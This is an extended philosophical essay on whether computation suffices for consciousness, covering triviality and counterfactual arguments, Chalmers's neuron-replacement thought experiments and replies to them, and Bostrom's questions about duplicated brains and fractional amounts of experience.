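In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson uses computational complexity, the study of how many steps it takes to solve a problem, to examine the claim that a waterfall plays chess. To use the waterfall, we would have to encode a chess position as a state of the water and decode a later state as a move. If the program for encoding and decoding could find the move just as quickly without the waterfall, the waterfall contributes nothing. The forum essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* also appeals to complexity against all three examples. Percy agrees that such mappings shift the work onto the observer. To assign the rock its labels, we must already know the automaton's run.

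Aaronson's test is about whether a system is useful to someone, but a conscious system need not be useful to anyone. Johnson quotes a harder case from Aaronson himself, in which a computer simulates your brain on encrypted data without ever decrypting it, and the only copy of the key is in another galaxy. The computation is easy to read with the key, but without it the machine seems to turn one random string into another. It is hard to believe that the distance to the key affects whether the machine is conscious. A defender of computation therefore needs a condition on how the machine's physical states relate to the computation, regardless of who can read it.

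Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini propose such a condition in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). On their robust mapping account, the physical states, not the mapping, must carry all the information about the system's development that the computational description attributes to them. Putnam's mapping fails because its labels are assigned after the run and only record what happened. But a system can have more than one robust mapping. Both readings of Shagrir's gate describe real regularities in its behaviour, so ruling out Putnam's mapping does not by itself settle which regularities matter for experience.

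### Machinery that never operates

In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Tim Maudlin identified a problem with the counterfactual condition. Suppose that running a certain program on a particular input is sufficient for an experience. A machine called Klara runs it on a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Since the program and the input are fixed, engineers can record every step of the run. They then build a second machine, Olympia, with its troughs laid out in the order in which the run uses them. An arm sweeps along the row and fills or empties each trough according to the record. Olympia would go wrong on any other input, so it does not implement the program.

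The engineers attach a copy of Klara to each trough, with a float that would start the copy if the water were at an unexpected level. Olympia would now respond correctly to every input, so it meets the counterfactual condition. But on the original input, no float moves, no copy starts, and the arm sweeps along the troughs exactly as it did before.

A computationalist has to say that attaching the copies makes Olympia conscious, and that jamming the floats would make it unconscious again. Maudlin thinks this is absurd, because he holds that two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experience over that period. If he is right, consciousness cannot depend on computation as Chalmers defines it.

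In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) directs a similar argument at Chalmers. Bishop grants that over a limited time an ordinary object reproduces only a program's trace, the sequence of states the program passes through on one run. He then asks what more a robot has when its control program supposedly makes it conscious. If the robot's inputs are known in advance, the program follows a single path, and its unused branches could be deleted without changing anything the robot does. If the deletions don't affect the robot's experience, the trace was enough to produce it, and every rock has that experience too. If they do, instructions that the robot never executes help determine what it feels.

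Percy describes Gary Bartlett's version, which is aimed at theories on which consciousness requires recurrence (feeding a signal back to an earlier stage). In it, someone deletes the loop after the signal has passed through it but before the signal re-enters the earlier stage. Either the loop was irrelevant, or it matters at a time when it no longer exists.

Functionalists can reject Maudlin's premise about activity. In Block's nation of China, the citizens whose turn never came still counted as part of the organization, and Nick Bostrom relies on counterfactuals to count minds. Some properties do depend on unused parts, as when a fire exit that nobody uses helps make a building legally safe. But the exit doesn't affect how warm the building is, and most people would expect an experience to be more like the warmth than the legal status.

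Colin Klein tries to keep both computationalism and Maudlin's premise. In *Dispositional Implementation Solves the Superfluous Structure Problem* (2008), he defines implementation by the dispositions of the material that is active in a run. A disposition is a tendency rooted in how a thing is made, and the thing can keep it even when something would prevent its effect. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, though it would not break if dropped. On Klein's view, a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, and it does not need idle machinery to do so.

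Klein's proposal removes the odd role of the floats, since attaching them does not change the dispositions of the arm or the troughs. It does not settle whether the arm's sweep is the activity the program describes, given that no trough in Olympia affects what happens at the next. A dispositional theorist also has to exclude Putnam's rock, whose states follow one another because of dispositions in its material too. The proposal therefore needs something like Chalmers's structural condition, restricted to the active parts.

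### Percy's trilemma

Percy says that computational theorists want the computation to have causal relevance, so that it helps to explain what people do. They also want substrate neutrality, and discrimination, so that some things count as conscious but rivers and solar systems do not. He argues that each computational theory he examines has to weaken at least one of these three.

The pressure comes mostly from the boundary of the system. A brain constantly exchanges heat, oxygen, light and forces with its surroundings, so somebody has to say which interactions belong to the computation. Percy considers several ways of doing this:

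- A physical property such as quantum entanglement or the shape of an electromagnetic field might mark a sharp boundary. A computer that merely simulated the property would not have it, so the theory would no longer be neutral about the substrate.
- Only interactions of one kind, such as electrical ones, might count. This also restricts the substrate, and it seems unmotivated, since ordinary computers freely combine electrical, magnetic and optical parts.
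- Every way of drawing the boundary might count. Then a person sitting by a river is part of a larger system that contains the same computation, as is every still larger system around them, and conscious subjects multiply without limit.

The theorist can resist the conclusion in the third case, because a system with a conscious part may not be a second conscious subject, just as a house with an oven in it is not a second oven. Percy considers this reply, on which only the part that exactly matches the computation is conscious. He objects that brains grow, change and contain redundant parts without losing consciousness, so the theorist must explain which additions are allowed. Physicalists need such a rule too, since a brain's physical boundaries are no sharper than its functional ones.

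Unlike many critics, Percy does not think the argument refutes computationalism. A system can have many possible arrangements without having many mechanisms. People often overlook this when they infer that a pail of water, with its roughly $10^{27}$ atoms, must be running almost any computation. Percy imagines a billion smooth grains of sand on a windless plain. They can lie in a vast number of patterns, but each grain can fall to the surface only once, so the grains cannot be chained into anything like a computer. Consciousness may therefore be rare if it requires an intricate enough mechanism.

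Existing theories don't specify a threshold for consciousness. Global workspace theorists say that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized systems, but on a minimal reading any component that feeds two others broadcasts to both. Percy thinks theorists must either specify a threshold and explain why experience begins there, or accept that consciousness is almost everywhere, which he finds less objectionable than most people do.

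### Intrinsic computational functionalism

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, accept that an observer-relative computation could not constitute consciousness. They require that the system have the relevant computation through its own physical organization, and that this organization show up in how the system's states affect one another when someone intervenes on them. They therefore distinguish implementing a computation from intrinsically realizing it. A system implements a computation if some mapping from its physical states to the computation's states preserves the transitions over the relevant range of inputs. It intrinsically realizes the computation only if, in addition, each group of physical states that the mapping treats as one state makes a causal difference within the system. A system can therefore implement a computation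 under a coding devised by an observer without intrinsically realizing it.

In earlier work they had given a precise way to find a system's states without labelling them. Let $b_x(w)$ be the output that the system gives if it starts in state $x$ and receives the sequence of inputs $w$. Two states count as the same functional state if no sequence of inputs could ever tell them apart:

$$x \sim y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad b_x(w) = b_y(w) \ \text{for every } w$$

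Grouping the states in this way yields one structure, whatever its members are called. But the definition depends only on what happens at the system's outer boundary, so a giant lookup table with the same outputs as a brain would have the same structure as the brain. Kanai and Ma now add interventions on the internal parts and measurements of them. Disrupting a feedback loop, for example, can then reveal a difference between the brain and the table.

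Their main result is that if consciousness depends only on this richer structure, then a simulation that really has the structure has the same conscious properties as the original. They don't claim that any present computer has this structure. They respond to the familiar complaint that a simulated storm makes nothing wet by demanding that the critic name the structure the simulation lacks.

This deals with Putnam's mapping and with arbitrary labels, but less well with the choices Percy describes. The grouping is fixed only after someone has chosen the inputs and outputs, and in the richer version a theory of consciousness determines which internal interventions count. That may be acceptable, since scientists generally need a theory to decide what to measure, but the mathematics alone does not identify the conscious system. The second criterion also concerns what would happen under interventions,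 so connecting the floats in Olympia changes the structure even if they never move. Anyone who accepts Maudlin's premise about activity will therefore object to intrinsic computational functionalism as well.

### Which functionalists the argument reaches

Putnam's argument works against a functionalist who holds that a system runs a computation whenever some mapping fits, and that running the right computation is enough for experience. Few people now defend both claims together. Chalmers's version requires separate parts to interact in the right way, so the rock is not a counterexample to it. It is still uncertain where the system ends and which of its real patterns matter.

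Causal-role functionalists are less exposed to Putnam's argument, because they don't define mental states by a formal table that has to be mapped onto physical states. Lewis's definition of pain includes wincing among its effects, and a rock doesn't wince however its states are labelled. The argument has even less force against a biological functionalist who includes effects on hormones. This protection weakens as inputs and outputs are described more abstractly, as in Block's example of the hobbyist who used the economy of Bolivia.

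Putnam extended his argument to automata with inputs and outputs, and claimed that anything with the right behaviour implements every automaton that would produce that behaviour. Functionalism would then be equivalent to behaviourism. Causal-role functionalists can resist this conclusion by requiring that the states between injury and wincing be genuine causes rather than arbitrary lists of physical conditions. They must then explain what makes a grouping of physical conditions a genuine cause, but scientists face the same question about any cause above the level of fundamental physics.

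Maudlin's argument applies more widely than Putnam's. A state can tend to cause wincing even if the circumstances in which it would do so never arise, and other parts of the body can affect whether it would. So a role functionalist who counts these tendencies must also say whether disabling an unused nerve could alter what someone feels. The role functionalist can give Klein's answer too, that only the dispositions of the active parts matter, but this makes the physical details of those parts more important than many functionalists wanted. Campero and colleagues give the triviality and counterfactual problems their lowest degree of force because neither rules out conscious computers.

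## The neuron-replacement argument for functionalism

Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) contains the best-known positive argument for functionalism. Chalmers describes two thought experiments in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons, and uses them to defend the principle of organizational invariance. According to this principle, if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organization has experiences that feel exactly the same.

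Chalmers describes functional organization much as he describes a combinatorial-state automaton, by how the parts affect one another and not by what they are made of. The grain is fine enough if the description settles everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks that a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain probably meets this standard. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since your sleeping twin might share your organization but not your experiences. Let $F(s)$ be the organization and current functional state of a system with physical description $s$, and let $E(s)$ again be its experience. The principle is then:

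$$\text{if } F(s) = F(s'), \text{ then } E(s) = E(s')$$

This is supposed to hold for any two systems that the laws of nature allow. Chalmers does not claim that it holds in every logically possible world, so a dualist can accept it too.

### Fading qualia

Suppose you are at a basketball game, with bright uniforms in front of you, a roaring crowd around you and a throbbing headache. A chip takes the place of one of your neurons. It converts incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, works out what the neuron would have done, and converts the result back. When a chip replaces the neighbouring neuron too, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so biochemistry survives only around the edges of the silicon. At the end of the series is Robot, which is all silicon and behaves just as you do. Chalmers argues as follows against anyone who thinks that Robot feels nothing:

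1. Chips could replace all your neurons, one by one, without changing your functional organization at any step.
2. Over the series, experience stays as rich as it was, vanishes suddenly, or fades.
3. It does not vanish suddenly, because a single neuron cannot make the difference between vivid experience and none.
4. It does not fade, because someone in the middle of the series would then be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
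5. Therefore experience stays as rich as it was, and Robot is conscious.

A sudden disappearance of experience would be unlike anything in the known fundamental laws, in which a tiny change in one quantity never makes another jump. We could also divide the replacement of the crucial neuron into smaller steps, until replacing just a few molecules would eliminate a full field of experience.

Chalmers argues against fading by imagining Joe, who is halfway along the series. If experience fades, Joe sees tepid pink where you see bright red and hears a distant rumble where you hear a roar. But he has your functional organization, so he complains about the noise and insists that the red is dazzling. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about his own experience. Falling asleep is different, because our abilities and judgements fade along with our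 experience.

Chalmers allows that experience might decline by degrees, and he rejects the cases in the middle for a separate reason. His argument therefore differs from the bad argument that a single grain of sand must be a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. It also applies to Block's nation of China, since tiny people could take over from the neurons one at a time. If these people then doubled up on their tasks and kept written records, a single person would eventually do all the work, as in Searle's room. Chalmers concludes that the whole system would have experiences, but he doesn't conclude that the worker would share them. The argument does not apply to a giant lookup table that merely behaves like you, because the table doesn't form your judgements and no series of small steps obviously leads from your brain to the table.

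### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where you see red. The fading qualia argument can't rule this out, because people in the middle of the series could have experiences as vivid and varied as yours, only slightly shifted, without being wrong about anything. Chalmers therefore adds another thought experiment, which compares systems in which silicon makes up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the brain. Ten unnoticeable steps cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so some neighbouring pair must differ by enough that one person would notice if he had both experiences. One member of that pair then gets a backup copy of the other's circuit, with a switch that puts either circuit in control. Flipping the switch back and forth makes an apple look red, then blue, then red again. Yet the person's functional organization stays the same, so he doesn't look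 startled, remark on the change or even lose his train of thought.

The circuit has to be fairly small, because switching half the brain might create a new person who had no reason to notice a change. Chalmers admits that the argument doesn't rule out shifts too slight to notice, or the possibility that experience depends on a system's speed or distant past. He also points out that molecules in your brain change constantly while your cells keep doing the same work. If such details mattered, your own qualia might be changing now without your noticing. A physicalist can answer that not every physical detail matters, and that neurons remain neurons through these changes.

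In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, but *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) reports that he has since reversed that ranking. One weakness of the dancing qualia argument is that the switch between circuits would hide any change in experience it caused. To notice a change, you must compare how the apple looks now with your memory of how it looked a moment ago, but the new circuit sends your memory and judgement exactly the signals that the old one would have sent. If experience does depend on what the circuit is made of, we should therefore expect the subject to miss the change. Doing the experiment would not help, because everyone already agrees about what the subject would report.

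### What our beliefs about consciousness track

Functionalists can make a related argument without any gradual replacement. You and Robot both believe that you are conscious, and you both reach that belief by the same causal steps. Suppose that you have experiences because you have neurons, and that Robot has no experiences because it has no neurons. This difference has no effect on what either of you thinks or says. Your belief is true and Robot's is false, but nothing about how you formed yours made it more likely to be true, so you are right only by coincidence. If our beliefs about consciousness track consciousness, then consciousness must depend on something that affects those beliefs, so it can't depend on a physical difference that leaves them all unchanged.

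Shoemaker's headache argument had the same basis, and the physicalist can again reply with the example of the coin and the slug. But this reply works only for a feature that has effects in the brain. Derek Shiller raises this problem for quantum theories in a comment on Parra's *It’s time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* (2025). Our beliefs are large-scale events, so if the facts about consciousness consist of quantum effects, those effects must influence large-scale events in a very targeted way. Shiller sees no obvious mechanism for this.

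Gómez-Emilsson, in *Consciousness Isn't Substrate-Neutral*, suggests that a special substrate could serve the brain as a hardware accelerator, speeding up certain computations. The interaction between this accelerator and the rest of the brain might then partly explain why people talk about consciousness as they do. But a chip that reproduced all the accelerator's effects would produce the same talk, so the suggestion answers the functionalist argument only if no such chip is possible.

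### Being wrong about your own experience

Searle imagined a patient whose experience shrinks as silicon chips replace his neurons. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice calmly report a red object. He still judges his experience correctly but has lost control of what he says. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could constitute this horror, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did when the patient was enjoying a game, and Searle would hardly attribute the horror to the silicon.

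If Joe's experience has faded, he must be calmly mistaken about it. Some people who lose their sight through brain damage insist they can still see, but Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Mogensen reports Block's objection that this begs the question by defining impairment in functional terms. If Joe's introspection is wrong about everything, it is impaired, even though each part passes on the right signals.

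Healthy people may also make large mistakes about their experience. Some say they experience rich detail from all their senses at any moment, while others say they experience only the few things they attend to. If people's experiences are broadly alike, one of these groups is badly wrong. Joe's mistake would still be stranger, because he would be wrong about the colour he was staring at.

Mallah, in *The partial brain thought experiment*, describes a case in which such a mistake seems unavoidable. Part of a brain is removed without being replaced, but the cut edges receive exactly the signals the missing part would have sent, so what remains works just as it would have in the whole brain. As more of the brain is removed, experience can't stay the same, and it presumably doesn't disappear all at once. Mallah thinks it becomes partial and need not grow dim.

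His example is a person who adds 23 and 45 in her head, gets 68, and notes that she didn't need to carry the one. Without the part that handles the units column, the rest of her brain still adds 2 and 4 in the tens column and still registers that there was nothing to carry, but it doesn't know that 3 plus 5 is 8. It can't detect the gap, because its inputs are the same as in a complete addition. Similarly, if the visual system is gone but the parts that form beliefs about experience remain, the partial brain believes it is having visual experiences when it isn't.

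Mallah is a functionalist, and he devised the case to answer Bishop, who argued that a robot's program could lose its unused branches without affecting the robot's experience. Chalmers had replied to Bishop that removing the branches gradually destroys the robot's beliefs, so the robot isn't left with false ones. Mallah finds this reply inadequate when the belief-forming parts stay intact and only other parts lose their branches. He prefers to treat the altered parts as missing, which makes the robot's experience partial. But he recognizes that an opponent of functionalism can treat silicon the same way. On that view, only Joe's remaining neurons contribute to his experience, so he has less and less of it, but what remains doesn't fade.

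The partial brain counts against the general claim that no conscious system could be thoroughly wrong about its experience. But it doesn't show that Joe is wrong about his, because Joe has a working chip wherever the partial brain has a hole, and the dispute is over whether a chip contributes to experience as a neuron does.

### Vagueness and holism

Mogensen tries to resist the argument without supposing that any clearly conscious person makes a massive mistake. He considers a biological theory on which consciousness is a kind of activity in neural tissue, just as water is H₂O and not any clear, drinkable liquid. He also assumes that it can be indeterminate whether a system is conscious, and that conscious brain activity is holistic, meaning that it forms one brain-wide pattern whose parts are conscious only because they belong to the whole.

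Suppose a certain pattern of brain activity constitutes your experience at the game. As chips replace your neurons, the pattern keeps its form, so it never turns into the pattern for some murkier experience. But it becomes less and less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

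| Stage of replacement | Your original vivid experience | Any other experience |
|---|---|---|
| early | definitely present | definitely absent |
| middle | indeterminate | definitely absent |
| late | definitely absent | definitely absent |

Joe is in the middle row. It is indeterminate whether he is conscious at all, so he isn't a clear case of a conscious person who is wrong about his experience. He doesn't have a faded experience either, and it isn't true of any particular neuron that replacing it ended his experience.

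Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't locate. If so, one neuron separates vivid experience from none. Mogensen argues that even this is acceptable. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over in fainter and fainter pencil, the writing fades, but the socks it describes are just as bright until there is no sentence left. In the same way, the process that carries an experience could degrade while what the person experiences stays vivid to the end.

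Sebastián and Martínez, whom Mogensen discusses, defend sudden disappearance with a mathematical model. Let $H$ be the vividness of experience, and let $L$ reflect the number of active neurons:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = LH + H^3 - H^5$$

Setting the right-hand side to zero shows that when $L$ is above $-\tfrac{1}{4}$, vividness has a stable positive level given by $H^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{1+4L}\right)$. At that threshold $H$ is still about 0.71, but just below it the only stable level is zero. Mogensen objects that we have no reason to think vividness obeys this equation, and that even if it did, $H$ would pass through every value between 0.71 and zero as it fell, so the person would have fading qualia for as long as the fall took.

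Mogensen needs holism to deal with a different order of replacement. Suppose chips replace all the visual neurons first. If the rest of the brain can produce experiences by itself, Joe now hears and smells the game but sees nothing, and he doesn't notice. On the holistic view, his hearing is conscious only as part of the whole pattern, so all his experience depends on whether the whole assembly still counts as a brain. Mogensen points out that Chalmers himself accepts a form of holism. Some reject holism because, like the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity need not be available for report, so they already have a reason to doubt that people can always tell what they are experiencing.

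Both assumptions are controversial. Many philosophers, Chalmers among them, think that there can't be borderline cases of consciousness, although the gradual evolution of animals from single cells makes a sharp boundary hard to believe in. The reply also suits biological theories better than field theories. It can become unclear whether something is a brain while its pattern of activity stays the same. But if an experience is an electromagnetic field, chips that produce different fields change the pattern itself, and the fields in between would presumably be different experiences. Field theorists therefore need another answer. (Nick Bostrom suggests that Joe has a smaller quantity of experience than you, with no change in its quality.)

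### The lens

Field theorists often deny that the replacement is possible in the first place, and some of them use a lens to explain why. Shine a laser through a mask with the letter A cut into it and then through a lens. At a certain distance behind the lens, the light forms the Fourier transform of the letter, which shows how much fine and coarse detail the image contains in each direction. If $f(x,y)$ describes the light leaving each point of the mask, the light at a point $(u,v)$ of the resulting pattern is, apart from scaling:

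$$F(u,v) = \iint f(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i (ux+vy)}\, dx\, dy$$

The integral covers the whole mask, so every point of the pattern depends on every point of the letter. A digital computer can calculate the same transform, but the number of steps grows roughly as $n \log n$ for an image of $n$ pixels. The lens produces the transform in the time light takes to cross the apparatus, perhaps 0.3 nanoseconds.

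Unlike a brain, the lens has no obvious units that pass signals to one another, so it is unclear what the chips would replace. The lens could be made of another kind of glass, but not of wood. A camera, a computer and a projector could together produce the same pattern, but with a delay. If the lens belonged to a network of lenses and lasers that constantly affected one another, this delay would disrupt the whole network.

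The brain may be partly like this. Neurons produce electric fields, and if those fields influence other neurons, as some experiments suggest, a chip that copies only the signals at a neuron's synapses will leave out that influence. Parra argues that anyone who wants to ignore such processes must show that they don't matter. He adds that a chip that had to calculate their effects would be too slow to be a functional equivalent, just as a self-driving car is useless if it takes seconds to recognize a pedestrian.

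The lens example supports a weaker conclusion than its proponents want. Someone could replace a small patch of the lens with any transparent material that bends and delays the light by the same amount, and the pattern would not change, because light from different patches combines only after it leaves the lens. The lens therefore has replaceable parts, though few materials are suitable. Functionalists can accept that few materials can do a given job. The difference in speed may not matter much either. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a chip that replaced a neuron would not have to work at the speed of light. Even if no other material could do a neuron's job, organizational invariance could still be true, because it concerns only what functional duplicates would experience if they existed.

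Functionalists can also include the field in the functional description. Chalmers already does this for glial cells, which support and surround neurons. If they contribute to the processing, they count as components, and the chips must replace them too. The description could also include the strength of the field at each place and its effects on nearby neurons. Mitchell Porter, who himself favours a physical theory of consciousness, comments on Parra's essay that the neglected processes require only a finer-grained simulation. Parra answers that if consciousness is a substrate, a simulation that leaves out the finer levels will not be that substrate. This is correct, but it assumes that functionalism is false.

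If functionalists include the field, their view loses some of the generality that made it attractive. As they add physical detail to the description, fewer systems share a human being's functional organization, and we can infer less from the replacement argument about anything that isn't a close copy of a brain. A computer program organized differently might be conscious, but this argument would give no reason to think so.

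Physicalists who accept the richer description have a problem too. If the field matters only because of its effects on neurons, anything else with the same effects could replace it, and the field theory becomes a detailed version of functionalism. To remain physicalists in the narrow sense, they must say that a device with all the field's effects on neurons, but without the field, would lack the experience. Yet someone who received such a device piece by piece would report no loss at any stage. These physicalists must then show that the device is impossible, or accept that this person could be wrong about his own experience.

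## Duplicated brains and fractional amounts of experience

In the fading qualia argument, Chalmers assumes that if Joe gradually lost his experience, colours would look duller to him and the crowd would sound quieter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that the amount of experience can also shrink while everything looks and sounds the same. His argument in *Quantity of experience* (2006) starts with two atom-for-atom identical brains, each of which would produce the same experience on its own, such as a throbbing headache. Bostrom asks whether the pair produces two headaches that feel exactly alike or a single headache with two physical bases.

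Bostrom calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. They disagree about the number of experiences, which can differ from the number of people, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once and two people might share one. He argues that the answer affects what we ought to do and what we can learn from evidence, in reply to physicalists who may suspect that the question is only verbal because both sides agree on all the physical facts.

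### Two headaches or one

If Duplication is true, copying a brain in agony creates a second agony, which is a strong reason not to do it. There is no such objection on grounds of pain if Unification is true, because the copy adds no pain. Unification also implies that torturing someone adds no pain to the world if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state already exists somewhere. Bostrom finds this implication far-fetched.

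The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, which he thinks is quite likely given the cosmological data. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, with probability one. If Unification is true, every possible pain would then exist whatever we did, so we could neither cause nor prevent pain.

Bostrom's second argument concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 K. In an infinite universe some observers will read 3.1 K even if the true value is 2.7 K, because of faulty instruments or hallucinations. We can still learn from our own reading if readings of 2.7 K are much more common in a universe where that is the true temperature. Let $f$ be the share of observers' experiences that are readings of 2.7 K, and let $T$ be the true temperature. The reading is evidence only if this ratio is greater than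 1:

$$\frac{f(\text{reading of 2.7 K} \mid T = 2.7)}{f(\text{reading of 2.7 K} \mid T = 3.1)}$$

The ratio is enormous under Duplication but exactly 1 under Unification, because under Unification each possible experience exists once in either universe, however many brains have it. If Unification were true, measurements would therefore give us no evidence about the temperature. Bostrom allows that a defender of Unification might find another way to block these conclusions, but he expects it to be less natural than accepting Duplication.

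The ethical argument is less clear when the experiences are good. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines isolated computers that run one pleasant human life $N$ times, with the same simulated surroundings and random numbers each time. Scanning one brain and copying the result would probably cost less than scanning $N$ brains, so if every copy counts in full, the most efficient way to do good may be to run the same life over and over. Kent asks whether this is worth $N$ lives or only about one. Someone who prefers $N$ different lives can still accept Duplication, because a second identical experience might exist but add less value than a new one. It is much harder to discount a second agony in this way than a second pleasure, but our moral judgements still don't settle how many experiences there are.

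Bostrom also appeals to intuition. If Unification were true, he says, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that no other brain in space or time had been in, and stop two minutes later. But this follows only if a shared experience belongs to just one of the brains. A defender of Unification can say that it belongs equally to both, so your brain produces experience the whole time.

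### Zuboff's brain exchange

In *One Self*, Arnold Zuboff (1990) defends Unification in that form. He imagines your brain and an exact duplicate at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same stimulation. A scientist instantly exchanges a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other, and later exchanges the remaining quarters one at a time. No single exchange seems to move you to the other end of the table. Yet by the end all your matter is there, just as if the scientist had switched the two whole brains. In that case, we would have said that you had moved. Zuboff finds it implausible that the order of events could make such a difference. He concludes that there was only one experience and one subject all along, present at both ends of the table.

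He compares an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has only one novel and one Huck. If someone swaps the first halves of the two copies, nothing happens to the novel, and if someone destroys one copy, the novel is still in the shop.

Bostrom replies that at every moment of the exchange there is one experience at each end of the table. There are two experiences whether we say that the brains changed places or that they stayed put and exchanged their matter. This seems right. If two ships exchanged planks until each was made of the other's timber, people might disagree about which ship was which, but there would have been two ships throughout. As for the novel, the shop has two copies of it, and Zuboff needs a reason to think that a pain is like the novel and not like a copy.

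Zuboff later argued that all conscious beings are the same subject, a view he calls universalism. He says an experience is yours because it is immediate, and every experience is immediate. His main argument is statistical. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm out of about 200 million reached the egg at your conception, and each of your ancestors depended on the same kind of luck. If any conscious being would have been you, your existence required no such luck. Closer To Truth's *Zuboff’s Universalism* raises the objection that only those who exist can wonder at their luck. Zuboff replies that this doesn't explain why the lucky one was you. Even if universalism is true, a single subject could have two headaches at once, so universalism does not by itself establish Unification.

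### A computer split lengthwise

If Duplication is true, there must be some point in the copying of a brain at which the second experience begins. To find it, Bostrom assumes that a digital computer running the right program would be conscious. The program simulates both a mind and the world it lives in, so two reliable computers that start it in the same state will stay in step. He then divides a single computer into two, beginning with one copper wire:

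1. Signals pass along the wire as the computer runs the program.
2. We imagine a plane that divides the wire lengthwise into an upper and a lower half. No current crosses the plane.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulating material where the plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulator, moves the two halves far apart, and adjusts the power supply so that each resulting computer has the original current and voltage.

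Once every wire, logic gate and memory register has gone through these steps, there are two computers and, on Duplication, two experiences. Bostrom places the doubling at step 3, because the second experience can't begin at step 2, where imagining a plane does nothing to the wire, and it is hard to see how it could begin at step 4, which only separates two circuits that already work independently.

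No current was crossing the plane, so the insulator changes only what would happen if something went wrong. Before step 3, if something blocked the upper half, the current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half. After step 3, it could not, and the two halves could process different inputs. Bostrom concludes that counterfactual dependence helps determine how many minds there are. He adds that Klein's dispositional account gives the same result, because the two halves have no separate dispositions to conduct or block signals until the insulator is in place.

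Anyone who accepts Maudlin's premise, that the same physical activity brings the same experience, will object that inserting the insulator shouldn't change how many experiences there are, because the same current flows before and after. Unless moving the halves apart makes the difference, either the undivided computer must already have had two experiences, or the separated pair must have only one, or computers must have none.

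### Copying a part and copying to a degree

Step 3 can happen gradually in two ways. In what Bostrom calls Case 1, an engineer fully insulates one component at a time. At first each gate becomes a pair of gates whose outputs merge before they reach the next pair. This creates no second experience, because a single gate is far too simple to support one. But as the engineer lengthens the separate stretches of circuit, one of them will eventually be large enough, and stay separate for long enough, that it would have produced an experience by itself. A second copy of that part of the experience then exists. The computer might have two experiences of the sound of a cello, for example, and only one of the sight of the room. (If experience is holistic, as Mogensen supposes, a part would produce nothing by itself, and no copy would appear until the engineer had doubled nearly the whole circuit.)

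This criterion also helps with a puzzle in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) about a computer that performs every computation twice for reliability. If every duplicate program counts separately, the computer seems to contain two observers. On Bostrom's criterion, it contains one observer if it merges the two results after every operation, but two if it runs the whole simulation twice without exchanging data between the runs.

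In Case 2, the engineer inserts a very thin sheet through all the components at once and slowly thickens it. Bostrom models the leaky sheet as a set of random devices, each of which lets a signal through with probability $P$. When $P = 1$ there is no insulation, and when $P = 0$ the insulation is perfect. If each device is randomly fixed open or closed at the start (Case 2a), some components are insulated and others aren't, so this is the same as Case 1.

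In Case 2b, the devices reset constantly. Signals will normally keep crossing between the halves, but every device might stay closed throughout the run, and the halves would then behave like separate computers by chance alone. With $P = 0.5$ and only 1,000 resets, the chance of this is about $10^{-301}$, though it would eventually happen given enough runs. If implementing a computation requires some reliability, and reliability is a matter of degree, it seems that the second experience must also exist to a degree.

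In Case 1, a growing part of the experience is duplicated, and each duplicated part has a complete second copy. In Case 2b, the second copy covers the whole experience but exists only to some extent. Bostrom asks whether we should then say that there are, for example, 1.78 experiences.

### A lucky run on unreliable gates

Rejecting Duplication doesn't avoid this problem, because it also arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. One of Bostrom's examples is an imperfect AND gate with these probabilities:

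| Inputs | Chance of output 0 | Chance of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Suppose that every component is equally reliable and that errors are independent. If each operation is correct with probability $r$, the chance that $n$ operations are all correct is $r^n$. For 1,000 operations at 99% this is:

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

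Only about one run in 23,000 will be free of errors, but that run will go through exactly the same states as a run on a perfect computer. If the program would produce an experience on a perfect computer, how much experience does the error-free run produce?

The answer is easier if each gate contains a reliable mechanism that a random device sometimes disables. If the device disables nothing during the run (Case 2b(i)), the program runs normally. If it disables some gates but they happen to give the right outputs (Case 2b(ii)), the computer only mimics the program. For instance, a gate that works 95% of the time and otherwise outputs 0 or 1 at random will be right 97.5% of the time, but 2.5 of those percentage points come from luck.

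In the difficult case, 2b(iii), the gates contain no such mechanism. Each has a 99% tendency to give the right output, and there is no further fact about whether it worked or was right by chance. Bostrom imagines a series of such computers. The first has perfectly reliable components and runs the program. The last has components whose outputs have nothing to do with their inputs, so it does not run the program, even if it happens to go through the right states.

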